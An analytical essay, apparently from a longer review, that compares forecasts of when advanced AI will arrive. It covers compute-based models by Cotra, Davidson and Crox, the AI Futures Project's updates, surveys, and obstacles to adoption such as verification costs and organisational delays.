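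Reliability is a bigger obstacle, because someone has to find the failures. If a person checks every attempt and the model tries again until it succeeds, the average cost is

cost per finished task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / probability of success

Suppose a task takes a worker an hour and costs $80, while checking a model's attempt at it takes 15 minutes and costs $20. Each attempt costs $5, within the range of $1 to $10 that Epoch AI gives for GPT-5 on tasks of about this length.

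| Cost of an attempt | Probability of success | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50% | $50 |
| $0.50 | 50% | $41 |
| $5 | 90% | $28 |
| $0.50 | 90% | $23 |

Cutting the model's price by 90% saves $9, but raising its success rate from 50% to 90% saves $22. Retrying also helps less than the formula implies, because METR's test results show that a model that fails a task once usually fails it again. If the model had a 50% success rate and the worker took over after one failure, the average cost would be $65, not much less than the original $80.

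If a program could check the work for free, the same unreliable model would cost $10 per finished task. This is a reason to expect early adoption in programming and slower adoption where only an expert can recognise a mistake. The 3% figure comes from tasks a program can score, so it may greatly understate the cost of using AI for other work.

### Why organisations may take longer

An AI system can be good and cheap enough to do a job before anyone uses it to do so. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if AI could make improvements as good as human researchers' at the same cost, companies might keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption.

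In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations and institutions limit how fast AI can spread. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower process in which people and firms learn to use those products. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because replacing a steam engine with a motor brought little gain until owners rearranged the whole factory around electric power.

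The same problem arises when AI speeds up one part of a job. If writing code is 30% of the work needed to release a program, a tool that did it instantly would let a team release at most 43% more programs. The team would still have to decide what to build and find out whether it worked for customers. To gain more, the team would have to change how it does this other 70% of the work. Anthropic's engineers report merging eight times as much code, but the increase in finished software could be much smaller.

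Rapid progress can even give firms a reason to wait. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* raises the question of why anyone should adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one will appear within months. Suppose that introducing AI costs a company $1 million this year and saves it $500,000 a year. If the cost will fall to $400,000 next year, waiting a year loses $500,000 in savings but avoids $600,000 in costs. If it will fall only to $700,000, the company should start now. Falling token prices alone rarely justify waiting, because a company can usually change models later. Waiting makes more sense when better AI will need less supervision or less custom software.

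Some of the necessary investment happens outside the firm. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* argues that a country's skills, institutions and infrastructure determine whether it can turn cheap AI into productivity. Poorer countries may therefore gain less from the same fall in price. Physical work also delays deployment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the physical side of scientific research to advance proportionally less than the digital side by 2030, although the gap would create strong incentives to remove the obstacles to physical work.

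Faster AI progress doesn't automatically shorten the delays set by rules and official schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from the pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Even an AI that analysed the data in a minute wouldn't have shortened that notice period.

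Developers may also delay a release or limit who can use a model. If time horizons double every four months and a developer holds each model back for six months, its newest model will have a horizon almost three times as long as its newest public one. Forecasters would then underestimate what the developer can do if they looked only at public models, and overestimate what everyone else can use if they counted unreleased ones.

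### Whether capable AI would speed up its own adoption

AI may spread faster than electricity did if it can do much of the work of deployment itself. A capable AI could write the software that connects it to a company's records, test it on past cases and teach employees how to use it. It could also work through the same email and documents as a remote employee, so the firm would have less to reorganise. New companies could build their operations around AI from the start and take customers from older ones.

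Epoch AI suggests that millions of digital workers might quickly acquire skills they lacked by pooling their experience. If one copy of an AI system got better at handling insurance claims, the next update could pass that improvement to every other copy, whereas each human employee needs training. The price difference would also give firms a strong reason to try using AI. An hour of debugging cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer.

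How much these advantages would shorten adoption depends on which steps take the time. Suppose a hospital needs five years to introduce a new system: three for software, planning and training, and two for trials and official approval. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the total would fall to 2.3 years. Making it a thousand times faster would save only another three or four months. To get below two years, the hospital would need faster trials or different rules.

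People have started using AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors, because it runs on computers and phones they already own. Messages sent to ChatGPT grew from 451 million a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later, according to figures Epoch AI uses. Gartner, a market research firm, expects organisations' spending on cloud computing designed for AI to nearly double in 2026, to about $42 billion. O'Reilly reports that, for the first time, Gartner expects more of this money to go towards running models ($23 billion) than training them ($19 billion).

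These figures show rapid growth in use, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. People can message a chatbot without changing how their employer works. Token counts and computing bills are also poor measures of output, because a model that reasons for longer uses more tokens and costs more to run on the same task. Evidence that AI was speeding up its own adoption would have to come from organisations that had changed how they work. For example, firms might take less time to introduce each new generation of AI, or produce more with the same staff soon after adopting it.

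AI developers face fewer of these delays than most organisations. They can use a new model internally before releasing it, their staff know how to work with it, and much of their work is programming that a computer can check. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore have little effect at first on the use of AI in AI research, but a larger effect later, because developers need revenue from other businesses to pay for more chips.

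## How the forecasts compare and how they have fared

Forecasters' median dates for advanced AI run from 2027 to after 2100, partly because the forecasts were made at different times. Cotra published a median of 2050 in 2020 and revised it to 2040 in 2022, and most newer compute-based forecasts give even earlier dates. The newest, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gives the earliest date. It predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and defines this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

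Several forecasts don't estimate training compute. In 2021 Davidson asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew little more than how long researchers had been trying to build it, an approach he calls semi-informative priors. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, extrapolated from the history of world output since prehistory in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

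The table lists the newest forecasts first. Forecasts marked "history" date from 2023 or earlier, and newer data have made most of their inputs out of date. The table also includes John Crox's 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model, described below.

| Forecast | Event | Training requirement (effective FLOP) | Growth of effective compute | Does AI research by AI speed up progress? | Median date |
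|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Extrapolated from AI's effect on research | Accelerating | Yes | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Extrapolated from uplift, time horizons and revenue | Recent trend, adjusted for AI's help | Yes | November 2027 to January 2030 (three forecasters) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | None | Up to each user | Up to each user | October 2032 |
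| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | None | Up to each panellist | Up to each panellist | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| GATE, 2025 | AI can do all tasks | 3e36 | Chosen by the planner | Only through spending | 2034 |
| Crox, 2025 | Full automation | 2e32 | 12x a year, then slower | Yes | About 2030 |
| Davidson, 2023 (history) | Full automation | 1e36 | 2.5x a year at first | Yes | About 2040 |
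| Direct Approach, 2023 (history) | Text that experts can't tell from human work | Upper bound from a scaling law | Past trends | No | 2029 |
| Cotra, 2022 (history) | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | Lower than in 2020 | Cheaper chips than in 2020 | Yes, informally | 2040 |
| Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model, 2022 (history) | Compute for transformative AI is affordable | Cotra's from 2020 | About 2x a year | No | About 2090 |
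| Semi-informative priors, 2021 (history) | AGI | None | None in the simplest version | No | After 2100 |
| Cotra, 2020 (history) | Transformative AI | Wide range around 3e34 | About 2.3x a year after 2025 | No | 2050 |
| Roodman, 2020 (history) | World output becomes infinite in the model | None | None | No, but output speeds up growth | 2047 |

Some of these dates depend on assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates don't account for any pause by governments or companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its median expert considers 80% likely. Its median date of 2050 therefore implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by then (half of 80%), and the median would be later without that assumption.

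### Forecasts that don't use compute

Semi-informative priors start from Laplace's rule, which says that if n attempts have all failed, the next has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Davidson thought these odds too high for a goal as ambitious as AGI. His central version gives the first year of research a 1 in 300 chance of success, so after n years without success the chance in the next year is 1/(300 + n). If the count starts in 1956, when AI research became a field, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is about 4%. Treating growth in researchers and compute as extra attempts raised his central estimate to 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.

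The method shows how much evidence someone needs before expecting AGI soon. It can't serve as a forecast in 2026 because it ignores what AI systems can already do. A model that completes 16-hour programming tasks is much stronger evidence about when AGI will arrive than another year without AGI.

Roodman's model assumes that growth speeds up as output rises, as it did over most of history, and its median path reaches infinite output in 2047. The date is better read as a sign that growth would become enormous within decades if the old pattern of acceleration resumed. Growth since the 1970s has been slower than the model predicts. The model also can't show whether AI would restart the acceleration, which is the main question for a forecast of transformative AI.

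A simpler method extrapolates revenue. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue was around $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1x a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. This would take 3.7 years instead of six if revenue grew 10x a year, as Anthropic's had, and about 12 years if growth fell to 2x. Every earlier industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off, so the calculation depends on the assumption that AI can replace workers everywhere.

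Surveys don't require choosing a model, but their results depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation. Metaculus users forecast a general AI system in October 2032 and a weaker version, which has to pass a set of tests, in August 2028. These forecasts aren't independent of the compute-based ones, because respondents can read Cotra's report or see METR's chart before they answer.

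### How the growth assumptions turned out

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with newer estimates from Epoch AI. Both forecasters came close on spending and chip prices but did not account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI estimates 200%, or 3x a year.

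Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 1.7x a year for image recognition. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a transformative model that nobody had trained. She said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main input. Her adjustment explains only part of the error, since even 1.7x would have been much too low.

Cotra's predictions are easier to judge alongside those from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about existential risks. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers on computing into Cotra's model but kept its compute requirement. About 31 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

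| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 |
| Growth of that cost | 1.3x a year from 2025 | 1.09x a year | 3.5x a year since 2020 |
| Growth of FLOP per dollar | 1.3x a year from 2025 | 1.2x a year | 1.5x a year since 2023 |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 1.2x to 1.4x a year | 1.5x a year, for image recognition | About 3x a year |

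The superforecasters' predictions were too low in every row, and Cotra's were too low in all but the first, though the superforecasters came closer than she did on algorithms. Their forecast for the largest training run of 2024 was already wrong by 2023. They predicted that the run would cost $35 million, which at their predicted chip prices would buy about 2.5e25 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before the forecast period ended.

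Cotra's errors partly cancelled out at first. At the price she predicted in 2022, $1 billion would buy 3.8e27 FLOP, about eight times what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. But algorithms improving 3x a year would become 243 times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, while she assumed the compute requirement would halve every two and a half years, which gives only a fourfold improvement. Overall, effective compute in 2025 was higher than her inputs imply by less than a factor of ten, which puts it about two and a half years ahead of her schedule.

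Most of the error in Cotra's date therefore comes from growth after 2025. Suppose a developer still had to increase effective compute by 7.5 orders of magnitude. At her rate of about 2.3x a year, this would take 21 years. Correcting only algorithmic progress to 3x a year would raise total growth to 5.2x and cut the time to 10.5 years. Correcting compute growth as well would raise the total to 12x and cut the time to seven years. This supports Astral Codex Ten's conclusion that algorithms were the main problem, but her spending forecast looks good mainly because the comparison stops in 2025. She expected spending to grow much more slowly from then on, and it hasn't slowed yet.

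### The superforecasters' dates

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives much lower probabilities that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 (her overall view in 2020) |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
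| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Expected spending growth accounts for more of the difference between the forecasts than any other input. Many superforecasters estimated the current cost of a training run and multiplied it by a modest factor. Cotra started from what a company would pay for a transformative model, and assumed spending would grow until it reached 1% of the economy. Her approach did better, probably because it allowed for companies changing their behaviour once they saw how valuable AI could be.

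The superforecasters themselves gave only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%. They presumably rejected Cotra's compute requirement, doubted that an AI model trained with that much compute would raise growth above 15%, or both. Some of their answers were also inconsistent, since they gave a 3% chance of the same growth by 2100, lower than their figure for 2070 despite the extra 30 years.

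Their dates of 2090 and later should carry little weight, since observed growth has exceeded the assumptions behind them. Their doubts about growth in world output are harder to dismiss, because changes in training compute since 2022 don't test them.

### Crox's recalculation

In early 2025, Crox updated Davidson's model in two ways. He raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5x to 12x a year, using Epoch AI's estimates of about 4x for training compute and 3x for algorithms. He also lowered the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP. The model then reached full automation in late 2028 instead of about 2040. (Astral Codex Ten gives 2043 for Davidson's original forecast, probably because it uses the median of his simulations and not the run with his best-guess inputs.)

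The lower requirement depends on how much work AI could already do. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 had used about 1e27 effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's central estimates, going from 1% to 20% automation takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the automated share by the same factor up to 20%, then going from 1% to 2.5% takes 0.6 of those six orders of magnitude. The requirement is then 5.4 orders of magnitude above 1e27, or about 2.5e32 effective FLOP, which is close to Crox's figure.

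The 2.5% share is a judgement based on METR's early tests and interviews with AI researchers. Raising the share from 1% to 10% would lower the requirement from 1e33 to about 3e31, a difference of less than a year and a half at 12x growth. The gap of six orders of magnitude is a bigger weakness, because Crox kept Davidson's guess but discarded the requirement it came with.

A simple calculation separates the effects of the two changes. It starts from 1e27 effective FLOP in 2024 and assumes steady growth, with no help from AI and no limits on spending.

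| Requirement | Growth per year | Steady growth reaches it in | Crox's simulation reaches it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 2.5x | 2047 | 2040 |
| 1e36 | 12x | 2032 | Late 2034 |
| 2e32 | 2.5x | 2037 | 2032 |
| 2e32 | 12x | 2029 | Late 2028 |

With steady growth, raising the growth rate alone brings the date forward by 14 years, and lowering the requirement alone brings it forward by nine. Making both changes brings it forward by 18 years rather than 23, because faster growth shortens the wait by less when the requirement is lower. In the simulation, the faster growth rate alone brings the date forward by about five years, and the lower requirement alone brings it forward by eight.

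The simulation gives earlier dates than the steady-growth projection in the slow cases because investment rises once AI becomes useful, and AI then speeds up research. It gives a later date in one fast case, where the requirement is 1e36, probably because Davidson's model limits how much of the world's computing can go into one training run. The steady-growth projection assumes that compute grows 4x a year for eight years, but it can't keep growing that fast once developers reach the limit.

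Crox's headline date of about 2030 is close to the average of three scenarios he made in a spreadsheet. In two of them, growth slows to reflect the cost of data centres. Full automation arrives in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, 2027 or 2028 in the central one and about 2035 in the conservative one. In the central scenario, AI's help brings the date forward by only one or two years, because developers would reach the requirement around the end of the decade without it.

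### Two versions of the same correction

In Astral Codex Ten's account of Crox's correction, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year and it actually grew 10.7x, whereas Crox gives 2.5x and 12x. The two figures for actual growth differ because of rounding. 10.7x is roughly 3.6x growth in compute multiplied by 3x growth from better algorithms, and Crox rounds the growth in compute to 4x, which gives 12x.

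The difference between 2.5x and 3.6x is harder to explain. Crox's number follows from Davidson's settings. The share of world output spent on computing grows 19% a year, the share of computing used in the largest run grows 55%, and world output grows 3%. Multiplied together, these give growth of 1.9x a year. Algorithms add about 1.24x, for a total of 2.4x before chips improve. Astral Codex Ten uses 3.6x both for the actual growth of compute and for the total that Cotra and Davidson expected. The repetition may be a mistake. If the 3.6x total is correct and algorithms improve 1.3x a year, then Cotra and Davidson expected compute to grow 2.8x a year.

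The choice of growth rate matters for judging the original forecast. If growth from 1e27 is steady, compute reaches 1e36 in 2040 at 3.6x a year and in 2047 at 2.5x. The choice makes little difference to the corrected forecast, since 10.7x and 12x a year give dates only a few months apart.

### How the newest forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times within a year, which shows how sensitive they are to recent evidence.

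| Published | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

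The ranges are much wider than the changes in the medians. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder as June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ends in April 2030. They use the same model and mostly the same data, so the difference in the later years comes from their inputs and how much each distrusts the model. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages.

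The November update relies heavily on a METR report about Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3x to 3x plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7x speedup from AI, which matches 2^0.8. In August, even their most aggressive distribution had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

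They then extrapolated in several ways to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations from their August model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The date was later when they also required AI's speedup to have been only 1.2x in May.

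These methods share much of their evidence, most of which comes from one company. If progress at Anthropic had sped up by only 1.3x, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2x by the same conversion, and there would be much less reason to change the August forecast. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors.

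In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as a serious possibility. He also thinks much of the change was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said similar things about their own progress.

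Naam's data on real work point the other way, but they don't directly contradict METR's estimate. The data come from OpenAI and Google, and he says Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. AI could also double the pace of research while failing at long tasks, if researchers give it many short ones.

### Definitions, inputs and structure

Forecasts differ in what they predict, the numbers they use and how their models work. In a few comparisons, mainly one of these differs.

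| What changes | What stays the same | Median dates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition, in the 2023 survey | Field of respondents | 2047 and 2116 | 69 years |
| Spending, chip prices and algorithms | Cotra's model and requirement | 2050 and about 2090 | 40 years |
| Growth and requirement | Davidson's model | 2040 and late 2028 | 11 years |
| AI's help with research | Cotra's requirement, nearly unchanged | 2053 and 2043 | 10 years |
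| How the model treats automated research | The AI Futures Project's approach | 2027 or 2028, and 2032 | 3 to 5 years |

The differences can't be added up, because they overlap and the effect of each change depends on the other assumptions. When Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, her most important reason was a lower bar for "transformative". She had imagined AI that could do almost all remote work, but came to think that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI could soon do the rest. The lower bar also reduced her estimate of the compute needed, since a model that only does AI research could be smaller and learn from shorter examples.

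Much of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and the Forecasting Research Institute's now comes from different definitions. The institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much broader target than a superhuman AI researcher. But Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so the two groups would disagree by decades even with the same definition.

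In compute-based forecasts, the predicted date seems to depend more on a model's inputs than on its structure. Whether AI helps with research changes the date by ten years when compute grows slowly, but by only a year or two in Crox's central scenario, because there is little time left to save. Structure matters more for what happens afterwards. In Crox's version of Davidson's model, algorithms become more than a million times as efficient in the two years around full automation, partly because new algorithms seem to improve the largest AI model instantly. When the AI Futures Project added the time needed to train each new AI model, very rapid progress became less likely in its own forecasts.

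GATE reaches a plausible date, 2034, from implausible assumptions. Potlogea and Ho report that the model predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Even with the options that make its planner more cautious, the model allocates about 15% of world output to AI investment in the first year, far more than actual spending. GATE's compute requirement is also over 10,000 times Crox's. The high investment brings the date forward and the high requirement pushes it back, so 2034 isn't good evidence for either assumption.

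### Whether the corrected models have passed a test

Replacing Davidson's inputs with data from 2020 to 2025 was bound to make his model agree better with those years. Astral Codex Ten observes that the corrected date of 2030 also matches what many people in AI now expect. This match is weak support for the model, since the same rapid progress shaped both the date and the expectations. The correction does show that the model combined its inputs reasonably, because updating them moved the date without any change to the equations.

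Cotra might have warned her readers better if she had treated her model's inputs as uncertain. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that she used single values for the falling price of compute and for algorithmic progress. If a forecaster had thought growth of 2.5x and 12x a year equally likely, the steady-growth calculation would have given a 50% chance of the requirement of 1e36 being affordable by 2032. Using only their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 5.5x, gives 2036 and no chance of an earlier date.

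Forecasts of the compute requirement are still almost untested. A run of 4e27 FLOP, the size that the trend implies for late 2026, would amount to about 3e30 effective FLOP in Cotra's terms if algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020. This is above her lifetime anchor but below her short-horizon anchor, so the absence of transformative AI is not surprising under her distribution. If algorithms have improved 10x a year, as Anson Ho thinks most likely, the run would amount to 4e33. Cotra gave about a 35% chance that this much would be enough, so if the run did not produce transformative AI, that would be mild evidence for a higher requirement.

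Astral Codex Ten argues that METR's results have already ruled out the short-horizon anchor, since AI can do tasks that take people seconds and hasn't been transformative. But Cotra's horizon describes training, not the length of the tasks a model can do. A model trained mostly to predict the next word could have a horizon of about a second in her sense and 16 hours in METR's.

The untested requirement would matter much more if growth in effective compute slowed from 12x to 3x a year in 2028. Starting from 1e27 in 2024, effective compute would then reach 2e32 in 2030, 1e34 in late 2033 and 1e36 in late 2037. Without the slowdown, it would reach all three levels between 2029 and 2032.

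Crox made predictions that people can check. He expected AI companies' revenue to grow between threefold and tenfold in 2025, and the AI Futures Project's figure of 4.1x falls within that range. He expected the leading model of 2025 to use about ten times GPT-4's training compute, and Grok 4 used about 17 times his figure for GPT-4. His aggressive scenario, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, looks wrong.

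Crox's predictions about automated research are harder to assess. In his central scenario, AI can do at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and 20% by the end of 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. These measures differ, because Claude could have been able to do many tasks it didn't lead. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. The figures fit a slower start and a faster rise than Crox expected, but they provide little evidence about whether 2e32 effective FLOP would automate everything else.

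AI 2027 offers a better test because its forecasters made detailed predictions and later graded them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% after more data arrived in July. The result depends on how they combine the predictions. In the original grading, they got 58 to 66% by averaging categories and 75% by averaging individual predictions.

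The scenario was less accurate about politics. It had the Chinese government bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which doesn't appear to have happened. But it put Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones, close to the seven months estimated from capability scores.

The AI Futures Project calculated in August that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. But grading the early part of a scenario only indirectly tests the later, most important part. Most of the predictions so far concern compute, revenue and test scores, which were already growing along known trends. The scenario's claim that AI research would then accelerate sharply is still unsettled, and the model its forecasters were using in August 2026 gave a lower figure for that acceleration than METR did three months later.
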